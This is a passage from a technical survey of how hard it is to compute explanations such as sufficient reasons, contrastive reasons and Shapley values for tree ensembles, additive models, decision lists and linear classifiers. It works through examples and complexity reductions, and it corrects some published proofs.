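where c is a constant and gᵢ is the total contribution of the trees that test feature i. This is an additive model. A majority vote of one-feature trees has the same form, with votes as the contributions.

Each feature affects only its own part of the sum, so the worst case for the whole sum is the sum of the worst cases. Suppose the prediction is 1, meaning F(x) ≥ 0, and define the possible loss of feature i as

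ℓᵢ = gᵢ(xᵢ) − (the lowest value gᵢ can take).

If the features in S stay fixed and the others vary freely, the lowest possible raw score is F(x) minus the losses of the free features. So S is a sufficient reason exactly when those losses add up to at most F(x). Given the lowest values, the check takes one pass over the features. If the prediction is 0, the same method works with the highest values, and the score has to stay below 0.

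Here is a loan application that a model approves when F(x) ≥ 0, with c = −1:

| Feature | Contribution now | Lowest contribution | Possible loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 3 | −2 | 5 |
| Payment history | 2 | −2 | 4 |
| Existing debt | −1 | −4 | 3 |
| Years in job | 1 | −1 | 2 |
| Age of account | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The raw score is −1 + 3 + 2 − 1 + 1 + 1 = 5. Income and payment history together are not a sufficient reason, because changing the other three features can lower the score by 3 + 2 + 1 = 6, to −1.

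As with a linear classifier, a program finds a minimum sufficient reason by fixing features in order of possible loss, largest first. In this example, it stops when the remaining possible losses add up to 5 or less. Fixing income leaves a total of 10, fixing payment history as well leaves 6, and fixing existing debt too leaves 3. These three features are a minimum sufficient reason. No two features would be enough, because even fixing the two with the largest possible losses leaves 6.

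To find the smallest contrastive reason, the program changes features to their worst values in the same order, largest loss first, until the total loss exceeds 5. Changing income alone brings the score to exactly 0, which still counts as approval. Changing payment history as well brings the total loss to 9, so the smallest contrastive reason has two features.

Researchers who study robustness, meaning whether small changes to an input can change a prediction, found the same easy cases. In *Provably Robust Boosted Decision Stumps and Trees against Adversarial Attacks*, Andriushchenko and Hein (2019) considered sums of T decision stumps, which are trees with one split each. They let every feature move by up to a fixed amount and computed the exact worst case in about T log T steps. Their algorithm handles each feature separately, sorting its thresholds and checking the score in every interval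 between them. A program can find the lowest contributions above in the same way.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *On $\ell_p$-norm Robustness of Ensemble Decision Stumps and Trees*, asked whether changing at most K features can change the prediction. This is the smallest contrastive reason problem. They solved it for one-split trees by sorting the losses in score that changing each feature could cause.

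The problem becomes NP-complete, even for one-split trees, when the total size of the changes is limited. Wang and colleagues proved this by a reduction from the knapsack problem, which is to choose items of high value without exceeding a weight limit. In the loan example, suppose the limit is 6, and bringing a feature to its worst value takes a change of size 6 for income and 3 each for payment history and existing debt. Changing income first, because it lowers the score most, reaches the limit and only brings the score to 0. Changing payment history and existing debt instead has the same total size and brings the score to −2. So finding the change with the smallest total size can be much harder than finding the one that involves the fewest features. Dynamic programming still works well if the sizes are small whole numbers, and Wang and colleagues use it with rounded sizes to get safe but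 approximate answers.

*Verifiable Boosted Tree Ensembles* (2024) shows that verification under a total budget is NP-hard for larger trees, even when thresholds on the same feature are so far apart that no small change to that feature can affect more than one tree. A knapsack algorithm is again fast when the numbers are small.

Computing completion shares can still be hard when each tree tests only one feature. If the features are yes-or-no, an additive model of such trees is a linear classifier, and counting completions is still hard when the weights have many digits. A plain majority vote is easier because the vote total never exceeds the number of trees, which makes dynamic programming fast.

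### Two features per tree

The tautology proof no longer works when each term of the formula has two literals. Its negation is then an AND of two-literal clauses, and checking whether those clauses have a solution takes polynomial time. If one literal in a clause is false, the other must be true, so each choice forces a chain of further values and an algorithm never has to search through combinations.

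Checking a sufficient reason is nevertheless coNP-complete for trees with two features each. A short derivation uses the ensemble's vote to count, whereas the tautology proof uses it only as an OR. The derivation starts from Max-2-SAT, the problem of deciding, given m clauses with two literals each and a number t, whether some setting of the variables makes at least t clauses true. This problem is NP-complete, although the case t = m is easy.

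The reduction has four steps.

1. Build one tree for each clause that outputs 1 when the clause is true. For x₁ ∨ ¬x₂, the tree tests x₁ and, if that is 0, tests x₂. It has three leaves.
2. Add constant trees so that a majority requires exactly t votes from the clause trees. If 2t − 1 is at least m, add 2t − 1 − m trees that always output 0. Otherwise, add m + 1 − 2t trees that always output 1. The total is odd in both cases, so there are no ties.
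3. Pick any input x and count the true clauses. If there are at least t, the Max-2-SAT question is already answered.
4. Otherwise, the ensemble outputs 0 at x. The empty set is then a sufficient reason exactly when no input makes t clauses true.

A fast check for sufficient reasons would therefore solve Max-2-SAT. The problem is also in coNP, as for any ensemble, so it is coNP-complete.

For example, take the four clauses

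x₁ ∨ x₂, x₁ ∨ ¬x₂, ¬x₁ ∨ x₂, ¬x₁ ∨ ¬x₂

with t = 4. Step 2 adds three trees that always output 0, so the ensemble has seven trees and needs four votes. Every input makes exactly three of the clauses true, because each setting of x₁ and x₂ violates exactly one. The output is always 0 and the empty set is a sufficient reason. Adding up the trees' separate best cases would give four votes and suggest that the output could be 1. This is why the method for additive models fails here: each tree can output 1, but they can't all do so on the same input.

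Adding up the trees' separate extremes still gives a bound. If the prediction stays the same even when every tree outputs its own worst value, the set is certainly sufficient. Otherwise, it may or may not be sufficient. Andriushchenko and Hein use this bound to train boosted trees that resist small changes to the input. On MNIST, a handwritten-digit dataset, their trees had a robust test error of 12.5 percent when every pixel could change by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1.

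The closest published result on this boundary is from 2016. According to Wang and colleagues, Kantchelian and colleagues showed that exact robustness verification is NP-complete for ensembles of several trees of depth two or more. A tree of depth two can test three different features, one at the root and one on each side.

With a summed score, the boundary between one and two features looks like this:

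| Question | One feature per tree | Two features per tree |
|---|---|---|
| Check a sufficient reason | linear time, given the lowest and highest contributions | coNP-complete |
| Smallest contrastive reason | sorting | NP-complete |
| Minimum sufficient reason | sorting | at least coNP-hard |
| Completion share | #P-complete, but polynomial time for small whole-number scores | #P-complete |
| Shapley values of the class | #P-hard, but polynomial time for small whole-number scores | #P-hard |

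### Splines, networks and boosted trees as components

Statisticians value additive models because they can plot each function gᵢ as a curve and see how the feature affects the score. In *Additive Models Explained*, Bassan and colleagues examined whether explanations of such models are also easy to compute. They compared three kinds of component:

- splines, which are smooth curves made of cubic pieces;
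- neural networks with a single input, which make up a neural additive model;
- boosted trees on a single feature, which make up an explainable boosting machine.

The answer can depend on which values the features may take. If every feature has a small, fixed number of values, such as yes/no or a five-point scale, the kind of base model does not matter. A program tries each value, records the lowest and highest contributions, and applies the rules from the loan example.

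Trying every value is too slow when a feature can be any whole number with up to q binary digits, since there may be 2^q of them, and it is impossible when the feature can be any real number. For splines, a program can instead calculate the extremes of each cubic piece to any desired precision, because they occur at the ends of the piece or at one of at most two turning points.

Networks are different because a network with one input can extract its binary digits and treat them as separate features. The network can compare a whole number x with a threshold using two relu neurons. If x has three digits, the network first compares x with 4, subtracts 4 if x is at least that large, and then does the same with 2 and 1. For x = 6 this gives the digits 1, 1 and 0. After n steps the network has n digits and can evaluate any formula on them. A neural additive model with only one feature can therefore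 be as hard to check as a formula with n variables. For real-valued inputs, the network can subtract a penalty from its output whenever a digit is neither 0 nor 1.

For neural additive models over such inputs, Bassan and colleagues conclude that checking a sufficient reason is coNP-complete and finding the smallest contrastive reason is NP-complete. The additive form still helps with finding the minimum sufficient reason, a problem that is Σ₂ᵖ-complete for ordinary networks. A program can use a solver for NP problems to find the extremes of each component separately, then sort the features. This puts the problem in Δ₂ᵖ, the class of problems solvable in polynomial time with such a solver, which researchers believe is smaller than Σ₂ᵖ.

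The paper claims the same hardness for explainable boosting machines, but this part of the proof is wrong. It builds trees that test whether x ≥ 2^j and treats the answer as a binary digit of x. This fails for x = 4, which is 100 in binary, because the middle digit is 0 but 4 ≥ 2 is true. If the trees for one feature have T thresholds in total, their sum is constant between neighbouring thresholds and takes at most T + 1 different values. A program can list these values in polynomial time, whether the feature is a whole number or a real number. The first three questions are therefore easy for explainable boosting machines on every kind of input the paper considers, and the proof can't be repaired unless P = NP.

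The paper also compares regression, where the output is the raw score, with classification. The difference matters for Shapley values. In an additive model, revealing feature i changes the expected raw score by the same amount no matter which features came before it, so its Shapley value is

φᵢ = gᵢ(xᵢ) − (the average value of gᵢ).

If the three income brackets in the loan example are equally likely, the average contribution of income is (−2 + 1 + 3)/3 = 2/3, and its Shapley value is 3 − 2/3 = 7/3. The formula printed in the paper mistakenly also divides by the number of features, since the values would then not add up to the difference between the actual and the average score. When Shapley values are computed for the predicted class instead of the score, the effect of revealing a feature depends on how close the other features have brought the score to the threshold, and the problem becomes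 #P-hard.

With the correction for boosted trees, the results are as follows:

| Values of a feature | Components | Sufficient and contrastive reasons | Shapley values of the raw score | Completion share, Shapley values of the class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A few | any | polynomial time | polynomial time | #P-hard |
| Long whole numbers or real numbers | splines | polynomial time | polynomial time | #P-hard |
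| Long whole numbers or real numbers | boosted trees | polynomial time | polynomial time | #P-hard |
| Long whole numbers or real numbers | neural networks | NP-hard or coNP-hard | #P-hard | #P-hard |

Computing Shapley values of the raw score also requires computing the relevant averages, which a program can do for common distributions such as the uniform one.

The sixth question, whether a feature is redundant, is easier to answer when inputs are real-valued. A feature is redundant if changing it never changes the class, whatever the values of the other features. Consider the classifier that outputs 1 when 2x₁ + 2x₂ + x₃ − 2 ≥ 0. If the features are 0 or 1, the first two terms add up to 0, 2 or 4. x₃ could change the class only if they added up to at least 1 but less than 2, so it is redundant. Deciding whether there is such a gap in the possible sums is coNP-complete in general. If the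 features can take any value between 0 and 1, the sums have no gaps. For example, at x₁ = 0.9 and x₂ = 0, changing x₃ from 0 to 1 changes the class. With such inputs, a feature of a spline model that can output both classes is redundant only if its curve is flat.

Bassan and colleagues suggest dividing each feature's range into a few bins, as many additive-model pipelines already do, and rounding the scores. Binning makes it easy to find a neural component's highest and lowest values. Rounding makes it possible to compute completion shares and Shapley values of the class with dynamic programming.

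### Adding pairwise interactions

Explainable boosting machines often include terms for pairs of features, such as income together with existing debt, because the effect of one may depend on the other. The raw score is then

F(x) = c + (the sum of all gᵢ(xᵢ)) + (the sum of gᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ) over the chosen pairs).

Bassan and colleagues leave the effect of such interactions to future work, but much of the answer follows from the two-feature derivation. A pair term can replace a tree with two features, so it can represent a clause of Max-2-SAT or an edge of a graph. If a model may contain any number of pair terms, checking a sufficient reason is coNP-complete and finding the smallest contrastive reason is NP-complete. Both results hold even when every feature is yes-or-no, so binning does not help.

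Shapley values of the raw score remain easy to compute because they are the sums of the Shapley values of the separate terms. For a term with two features, computing those values takes only a few averages.

How hard the other questions are depends on how many pairs there are and how they connect. A program can choose one feature from each pair and try every combination of values for the chosen features. Each combination leaves an additive model, which the program can handle as in the loan example. Ten pairs of yes-or-no features require at most 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations, but with 100 bins per feature there could be 100¹⁰. If the pairs form no closed loops, checking a sufficient reason takes polynomial time even with many pairs and many bins. The program starts with a feature that belongs to only one pair, records its worst contribution for each value of its partner, removes it, and repeats.

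## Does it help to use fewer trees?

Using fewer trees helps. A program can list every combination of leaves that an input can reach, then use the list to answer four of the five questions. The exception is the minimum sufficient reason, which is NP-hard to find even for a single tree. However, the list can grow exponentially with the number of trees, so this method suits ensembles of three or four trees much better than forests of a hundred.

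### Listing the combinations of leaves

Every input reaches exactly one leaf in each tree. The algorithm therefore goes through all the ways of choosing one leaf from each tree. For each choice, it takes these steps:

1. Compare the paths to the chosen leaves. If one path requires xᵢ = 0 and another requires xᵢ = 1, no input reaches both leaves, so discard the combination.
2. Otherwise, collect all the values that the paths require. The inputs with these values are exactly the ones that reach the chosen leaves.
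3. Apply the voting rule to the leaves' outputs. The result is the class of all these inputs.

With k trees of at most m leaves each, there are at most m^k combinations, and each takes only polynomial time to process.

The three trees from the first section, T₁ = x₁ ∧ x₂, T₂ = x₂ ∧ x₃ and T₃ = x₁ ∨ x₄, have three leaves each, which makes 27 combinations. Eighteen of them contain a contradiction. These nine remain:

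| Required values | Votes of T₁, T₂, T₃ | Class | Inputs | Features that differ from 1111 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ = 0, x₂ = 0, x₄ = 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 2 | 1, 2, 4 |
| x₁ = 0, x₂ = 0, x₄ = 1 | 0, 0, 1 | 0 | 2 | 1, 2 |
| x₁ = 0, x₂ = 1, x₃ = 0, x₄ = 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 1 | 1, 3, 4 |
| x₁ = 0, x₂ = 1, x₃ = 0, x₄ = 1 | 0, 0, 1 | 0 | 1 | 1, 3 |
| x₁ = 0, x₂ = 1, x₃ = 1, x₄ = 0 | 0, 1, 0 | 0 | 1 | 1, 4 |
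| x₁ = 0, x₂ = 1, x₃ = 1, x₄ = 1 | 0, 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| x₁ = 1, x₂ = 0 | 0, 0, 1 | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| x₁ = 1, x₂ = 1, x₃ = 0 | 1, 0, 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| x₁ = 1, x₂ = 1, x₃ = 1 | 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 2 | none |

Each of the sixteen inputs belongs to exactly one row, because no input reaches two leaves of the same tree.

The program tests whether {1, 2} is a sufficient reason at 1111 by checking the rows that allow x₁ = x₂ = 1. These are the last two rows, and both have class 1, so the set is sufficient. The set {2, 3} fails because the row for the input 0110 allows x₂ = x₃ = 1 but has class 0. The smallest contrastive reason is {2}, the shortest entry in the last column among the rows with class 0. The rows with class 1 contain 1 + 2 + 2 = 5 inputs, so the completion share with nothing fixed is 5/16.

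Computing Shapley values of the class takes a little more work. If the features are independent, the probability of a row is the product of the probabilities of its required values, and the expected output is the sum of these row probabilities over the rows with class 1. Bassan and colleagues then use a theorem by Van den Broeck and colleagues that reduces Shapley values to such expected outputs. A program can also treat each row with class 1 as a separate model, which outputs 1 on the row's inputs and 0 elsewhere, and add up the Shapley values of these models. For feature 2 at 1111, the three rows contribute 11/192, 16/192 and 56/192, which add up to 83/192, the same value as in the first section.

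Repeated checks also produce a subset-minimal sufficient reason, by dropping features one at a time as in the first section. One check per feature is enough. If a set is not sufficient, none of its subsets are, so a feature that the program has to keep can't become unnecessary later. The order of the checks can change the result. Trying the features in the order 4, 3, 2, 1 gives {1, 2}, the minimum, instead of the {2, 3, 4} found earlier.

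Ordyniak and colleagues proved the m^k bound first, in 2024, by merging the ensemble into a single tree. They attach a copy of the second tree to every leaf of the first, a copy of the third tree to every leaf of the result, and so on. Each final leaf gets the majority class of the k leaves on its path. The merged tree has at most m^k leaves, and known algorithms for single trees can find a subset-minimal sufficient reason or the smallest contrastive reason in it. Each of its leaves corresponds to one combination of leaves from the original trees, so merging the trees takes the same work as listing those combinations. Bassan and colleagues extended the result to completion shares, Shapley values and weighted votes. The method also works for boosted trees, because the program can add up the numbers at the chosen leaves instead of counting votes.

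### How many trees are few enough?

The number of combinations depends much more on the number of trees than on their size:

| Trees | Leaves per tree | Combinations | Time at a billion per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 32 | 32,768 | 33 microseconds |
| 10 | 32 | about 10¹⁵ | 13 days |
| 100 | 32 | about 10¹⁵⁰ | about 10¹³⁴ years |
| 3 | 64 | 262,144 | 0.3 milliseconds |
| 24 | 8 | about 5 × 10²¹ | 150,000 years |

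The last two ensembles both have 192 leaves in total. Bassan and colleagues advise practitioners who care about explanations to use a few deep trees rather than many shallow ones, and by this measure the advice looks clearly right.

Whether using fewer trees helps depends on how much deeper they become. A full tree of depth d has 2^d leaves, so k of them have at most 2^(dk) combinations of leaves. Halving the number of trees doesn't lower this bound if their depth doubles. For example, the bound is 2^50 for both ten trees of depth 5 and five trees of depth 10, although the second ensemble has sixteen times as many leaves.

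The bound can also be far too high. Suppose the 24 small trees use only 20 yes-or-no features between them. Then there are only 2²⁰, or about a million, possible inputs. Each input belongs to one combination, so at most a million or so of the 5 × 10²¹ combinations are free of contradictions. A program that adds the trees one at a time and immediately drops contradictory combinations never has to store more than that.

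At the other extreme, suppose no two of the 24 trees share a feature. Then all 5 × 10²¹ combinations are possible, but checking a sufficient reason is easy. The program checks each tree separately and counts those that could vote against the prediction. Since the trees share no features, all the counted trees can do so on the same input. Splitting the 192 leaves among 96 trees with two leaves each gives about 8 × 10²⁸ combinations. But each tree then tests only one feature, so the sorting method from the last section finds the minimum sufficient reason.

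A small value of m^k therefore guarantees that an ensemble is easy to explain, but a large value doesn't mean that it is hard. Solvers that search for a single counterexample, without listing every combination, can often handle much larger forests. The advice is also only about making explanations easier to compute, so anyone who follows it still has to find out whether three large trees predict as well as 24 small ones.

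### Compatible leaves form a clique

Checking whether a set of features S is a sufficient reason can also be treated as a graph problem. Bassan and colleagues fix the features in S and remove the branches that contradict them. Each remaining leaf that votes against the prediction becomes a node, and two nodes share an edge if their leaves belong to different trees and their paths don't contradict each other. S is insufficient exactly when the graph has a clique with enough nodes to change the prediction.

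For {2, 3} at 1111, two leaves that vote 0 remain after fixing x₂ = x₃ = 1: x₁ = 0 in T₁, and x₁ = 0, x₄ = 0 in T₃. They are compatible, so they form a clique of size two. Two votes are enough to change the outcome, so {2, 3} is not sufficient. For {1, 2}, the only remaining leaf that votes 0 is x₃ = 0 in T₂, so there is no such clique.

Under the tie rule used here, changing a 0 to a 1 takes ⌈k/2⌉ votes, and changing a 1 to a 0 takes ⌊k/2⌋ + 1. The published proof uses ⌈k/2⌉ for both, which wrongly lets a tie change a 1 to a 0 when the number of trees is even. Using ⌊k/2⌋ + 1 for that direction fixes the proof.

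Changing the vote requires one input that reaches all the leaves in the clique. Such an input exists if every two of the leaves are joined by an edge, meaning that some input reaches both, because each leaf restricts each feature separately. If no value of a yes-or-no feature is allowed by all the leaves, then one leaf requires yes and another requires no. For a numerical feature, each leaf allows an interval of values, and if every two of these intervals overlap, they all have a point in common.

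Conditions that involve several features jointly can be impossible to satisfy together even when every two of them are compatible. For yes-or-no features, any two of the conditions x₁ ≠ x₂, x₂ ≠ x₃ and x₁ ≠ x₃ can hold together, but all three can't. A linear classifier also restricts its features jointly, so the method doesn't carry over to ensembles of linear models.

The graph also allows a faster search. A clique needs leaves from only about half of the trees, since the others can't undo a majority. To overturn a 0 from ten trees with 32 leaves each, a program can go through the 252 groups of five trees and the combinations of leaves within each group, which is about 8.5 billion combinations instead of 10¹⁵. The same shortcut finds the smallest contrastive reason. It doesn't work for completion shares, because several groups of trees may form a majority on the same input, and the program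 would count that input more than once.

### The exponent has to grow

Listing the leaves shows that these problems are in XP, but a fixed-parameter tractable algorithm, whose exponent doesn't grow with k, would be much better. Ordyniak and colleagues showed that no such algorithm exists for checking sufficient reasons or finding contrastive ones, under the usual assumption that FPT and W[1] differ. Their proof turns instances of a clique problem into ensembles, and Bassan and colleagues give a similar proof.

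An ensemble of five trees can encode whether a graph contains a triangle. In this example, the graph's nodes fall into three groups of four, with edges only between different groups. Each group has its own two yes-or-no features, which select one of its nodes, so there are six features in total. For each pair of groups, a tree with 16 leaves reads the four relevant features and outputs 1 if the two selected nodes share an edge. Two more trees always output 0. A majority requires three votes, so the ensemble outputs 1 only if all three pairs of selected nodes share an edge. At an input with output 0, the empty set is a sufficient reason exactly when the graph has no triangle.

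For k groups, the same construction needs k(k − 1) − 1 trees. Larger groups make the trees larger, but the number of trees depends only on k, so an FPT algorithm for checking sufficient reasons would yield one for cliques. In an extended version from 2025, Ordyniak and colleagues proved that the problems remain hard even if all the trees test their features in the same order.

With the number of trees as the parameter, Bassan and colleagues arrive at these classes:

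| Question | Complexity |
|---|---|
| Check a sufficient reason | coW[1]-complete |
| Smallest contrastive reason | W[1]-hard, in W[P] |
| Completion share | #W[1]-complete |
| Shapley values of the class | #W[1]-hard, in XP |

The class coW[1] is W[1] with yes and no answers swapped. The class #W[1] is the counting version of W[1], and counting cliques of size k is complete for it. Computing Shapley values is also #W[1]-complete if the distribution is uniform.

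The problem of finding a smallest contrastive reason has no exact classification yet. The standard definition of W[1] uses constant-depth logical circuits that check a choice of k items. Here the items are leaves, and the circuit would have to count how many features they change. That number can be much larger than k, and too large for a constant-depth circuit to count. W[P] allows circuits of any depth, so the problem is in W[P], which is contained in XP.

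None of these results rules out an exponent smaller than k. For checking sufficient reasons and finding the smallest contrastive reason, the search over half of the trees already reduces it to about k/2.

### Few trees with few leaves

Bounding the number of leaves per tree as well makes the problems fixed-parameter tractable. With at most eight leaves per tree, for example, k trees have at most 8^k combinations of leaves, so the exponential part of the running time no longer depends on the size of the input. Bassan and colleagues state this result for four of the questions, leaving out the minimum sufficient reason, and say it holds even if the trees are arbitrarily large.

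A binary tree with m leaves has exactly m − 1 tests, so a tree with few leaves must be small. An ensemble of k such trees tests at most k(m − 1) features, and no other feature can affect the prediction. Even a program that tries every setting of the tested features therefore runs in fixed-parameter tractable time. For three trees with eight leaves each, it would try at most 2²¹, or about two million, settings, compared with 512 combinations of leaves. Trying combinations of leaves is much faster, but it isn't needed to prove tractability. Finding a minimum sufficient reason is fixed-parameter tractable too, since a program can check every subset of the tested features.

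Ordyniak and colleagues had proved a stronger result for majority votes, one that allows large trees. Finding minimum sufficient and contrastive reasons is fixed-parameter tractable if the parameter combines the number of trees with the largest number of leaves any tree has for its rarer class. A tree that tests whether 100 features all equal 1 has 101 leaves, but only one of them outputs 1, so only that leaf counts.

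The proof converts the ensemble into a logical circuit with one AND gate for each rarer-class leaf. Without these gates, the circuit would be a tree or a collection of trees, so a general theorem about circuits that are close to trees provides an algorithm. Closeness is measured by rank-width, which here is at most 3 · 2^R, where R is the total number of rarer-class leaves. For ten trees with five such leaves each, this bound is about 3 × 10¹⁵, and the running time grows quickly with rank-width. The theorem therefore establishes the problem's complexity class but doesn't provide a practical program.

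### Decision lists and decision sets

Using few base models helps only if each of them is easy to explain on its own. A decision list is a sequence of if-then rules in which the first rule that applies determines the class. Ordyniak and colleagues give this example, with the features renamed here:

- if x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 1, output 0;
- else if x₁ = 0 and x₃ = 0, output 1;
- else if x₂ = 0 and x₃ = 1, output 0;
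- else output 1.

An input reaches the last rule of a decision list only if it matches none of the earlier ones, so the inputs that reach it need not form a box. Finding such an input can require satisfying an AND of ORs, so finding a subset-minimal sufficient reason is coNP-hard for a single list, as it is for a single decision set. Finding any contrastive reason is NP-hard for both. These results hold even when each rule has at most three conditions. Reducing the number of lists in an ensemble therefore doesn't by itself make these problems tractable.

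It does help to limit both the number of lists or sets and the number of rules in each. With the two numbers combined as the parameter, finding either kind of reason becomes fixed-parameter tractable, even finding a smallest one. The proof again uses circuits that are close to trees.

A more direct algorithm finds small contrastive reasons, and when there are only a few lists, it needs no limit on the number of rules. Consider the input 001, for which the third rule in the example outputs 0. To change the output, the algorithm picks a target rule that outputs 1, in this case the second rule, which requires x₁ = 0 and x₃ = 0. Since x₁ is already 0, the algorithm changes only x₃. The first rule still doesn't apply, so the second rule determines the output, and {3} is a contrastive reason.

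If the target is the last rule, the program has to stop the third rule from applying. Changing x₂ does this without making any other earlier rule apply, so {2} is also a contrastive reason. Changing x₃ instead makes the second rule apply, so the program then has to change x₁ too.

For an ensemble, the program picks one target rule in each list so that together the rules change the vote. Whenever an earlier rule still applies, it tries each way of breaking one of that rule's conditions. With k lists of at most r rules, at most a conditions per rule and at most d changed features, it explores about r^k · a^d branches. For three lists of 20 rules, with four conditions per rule and up to three changed features, that is about half a million branches.

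Ordyniak and colleagues leave open whether their algorithms for ensembles extend to more than two classes. They also leave open when weighted voting might allow efficient algorithms, especially if the weights are small. With only a few trees, listing the leaves handles both cases, because the program can apply any voting rule to the leaves' outputs. The questions remain open for the fixed-parameter results and for ensembles of lists and sets.

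Exact sufficient reasons are often too large to be useful, so researchers later studied reasons that have to hold only with a given probability. In *Computing Probabilistic Explanations for ML Models*, Ordyniak, Rychlicki and Szeider (2026) prove that finding a smallest such reason for decision trees, lists and sets is fixed-parameter tractable, with certain structural properties of the model as the parameter.

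## Why are two linear models already hard to explain?

Most explanations of a tree ensemble take polynomial time if it has only a few trees, but limiting the number of linear classifiers doesn't help in the same way. Bassan and colleagues proved that checking a sufficient reason is coNP-complete for a vote of just two linear classifiers, although it takes polynomial time for one.

### Hitting a target sum

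The proof uses subset sum, the NP-complete problem of deciding whether some of the numbers in a list add up to a given target. Take the numbers 3, 5 and 7 and the target 8. Each number becomes a feature, and xᵢ = 1 means that the sum includes that number. One classifier outputs 1 when the sum is at most 7, and the other outputs 1 when it is at least 9:

f₁(x) = 1 exactly when −3x₁ − 5x₂ − 7x₃ + 7½ ≥ 0,

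f₂(x) = 1 exactly when 3x₁ + 5x₂ + 7x₃ − 8½ ≥ 0.

A tie counts as a yes, so one vote is enough for the ensemble to output 1.

| Input | Sum | f₁ | f₂ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 000 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 100 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 010 | 5 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 001 | 7 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 110 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 101 | 10 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 011 | 12 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 111 | 15 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

At the input 000 the output is 1, and the only way to change it is to switch on features 1 and 2 and leave feature 3 off, so the empty set is not a sufficient reason. If the target is 11 instead, one classifier tests for sums of at most 10 and the other for sums of at least 12. No selection of the three numbers adds up to 11, so every input gets exactly one vote and the empty set is a sufficient reason.

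The same construction works for any list of whole numbers and any target. A program that checks sufficient reasons for two linear classifiers can therefore solve subset sum.

The tie rule makes no difference. If a tie counted as a no, both classifiers would have to vote yes for the ensemble to output 1. With the tests "at least 8" and "at most 8", that would happen only when the sum is exactly 8.

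Even a subset-minimal sufficient reason is hard to find for two linear models, though finding one for a few trees takes polynomial time. If the empty set is sufficient, it is the only subset-minimal sufficient reason. A program that finds such a reason for the input 000 therefore determines whether any selection of the numbers adds up to the target.

### Changing as few features as possible

When the target is 8, the smallest contrastive reason at 000 is {1, 2}, but when the target is 11, there is none. So deciding whether two linear classifiers have a contrastive reason is NP-complete, even with no limit on the reason's size.

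Bassan and colleagues use the same two classifiers to prove that finding a smallest contrastive reason is hard, but they start from a version of subset sum that requires exactly d numbers. This doesn't quite work, because a contrastive reason may have fewer than d features. Take the numbers 3, 5 and 7, the target 8 and d = 3. All three numbers add up to 15, so the exact-size problem has no solution, but {1, 2} is a contrastive reason because 3 + 5 = 8. Starting from ordinary subset sum and setting d = n repairs the proof.

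Another pair of classifiers does encode the exact-size version. For the numbers 3, 5 and 7, the target 8 and d = 2, it is

g₁(x) = 1 exactly when 3x₁ + 5x₂ + 7x₃ ≤ 7½,

g₂(x) = 1 exactly when 4x₁ + 2x₂ + 0x₃ ≤ 5½.

Both classifiers output 1 at 000, and changing the prediction requires a sum of at least 8 in g₁ and at least 6 in g₂. Each coefficient in g₂ is 7 minus the corresponding coefficient in g₁, so each feature switched on adds 7 to the two sums combined. Two features add 14, which equals 8 + 6, so the sums must be exactly 8 and 6. Only features 1 and 2 give those sums.

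For this pair, checking a sufficient reason is easy. Switching on a feature never moves either classifier towards outputting 1, so it is enough to check the worst case for both, which is the input with all free features switched on. The same method works whenever each feature pushes all the classifiers in the same direction. But even then, finding the smallest contrastive reason is NP-hard.

### Boxes and half-spaces

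Bassan and colleagues conclude that k trees are strictly more c-interpretable than k linear classifiers on all five questions:

| Question | k trees, for each fixed k | k linear classifiers |
|---|---|---|
| Check a sufficient reason | polynomial time | coNP-complete from k = 2 |
| Smallest contrastive reason | polynomial time | NP-complete from k = 2 |
| Minimum sufficient reason | NP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete from k = 5 |
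| Completion share | polynomial time | #P-complete from k = 1 |
| Shapley values of the class | polynomial time | #P-hard from k = 1 |

The last two rows already differ for a single model, so voting isn't the cause there.

Two base models of either kind can vote in only four ways, and k can vote in at most 2^k, so the number of possible votes doesn't explain the difference in the other rows. A program could check a sufficient reason by listing the vote patterns that would change the prediction and then testing whether any completion produces one of them, but that test is difficult.

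For trees, the inputs that reach a given combination of leaves form a box, meaning each feature has its own range of allowed values. The program can therefore look for contradictions one feature at a time.

A linear classifier instead divides the inputs with a flat boundary, and each vote corresponds to the half-space on one side of it. A single half-space is also easy to test, because the program can set each free feature to whichever value moves the sum in the right direction. With two half-spaces, the same feature may need to be 1 for one condition and 0 for the other. In the subset-sum example, both classifiers output 0 only in the strip where the sum lies between 7½ and 8½. The program has to consider all the features together to determine whether that strip contains a yes-or-no input.

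Adding one linear classifier to a few trees does not cause this problem. For each combination of leaves, the program fixes the features that the leaves require and then has only one linear condition to test. Adding a second linear classifier makes the ensemble hard to explain again, as Bassan and colleagues point out.

The comparison also depends on the features being yes-or-no. If they can take any value between 0 and 1, the target 11 can be reached with x₁ = x₂ = 1 and x₃ = 3/7, since 3 + 5 + 3 = 11. Testing a vote pattern then means finding real numbers that satisfy a list of linear inequalities. This is a linear program, which takes polynomial time to solve. An algorithm can therefore check a sufficient reason for k linear classifiers by solving at most 2^k linear programs.

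With real-valued features, checking is easier for linear classifiers than for trees, the reverse of the order with yes-or-no features. It is fixed-parameter tractable for k linear classifiers, since k affects only the factor 2^k in the running time. It remains coW[1]-hard for k trees, because a tree can still treat a feature as yes-or-no by testing whether it is above ½. Bassan and colleagues state that their proofs for linear classifiers carry over to real-valued features, but for checking with a fixed number of classifiers, that can't be true unless P = NP.

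Finding the smallest contrastive reason stays hard for two linear classifiers with real-valued features. The pair g₁ and g₂ is an example, because a partly switched-on feature adds less than 7 to the two sums. With only two features, neither can be reduced much, and only features 1 and 2 can change the prediction.

### Short weights

Subset sum is hard only if the numbers can be long. When they are short, a program can keep a table of the sums it can reach, adding one number at a time. For 3, 5 and 7, the table grows from {0} to {0, 3}, then to {0, 3, 5, 8} and finally to {0, 3, 5, 7, 8, 10, 12, 15}. It contains 8 but not 11. For 100 numbers of up to 127, the table has at most 12,701 entries. For 100 numbers with 30 digits each, it could have 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, entries if every selection had a different sum.

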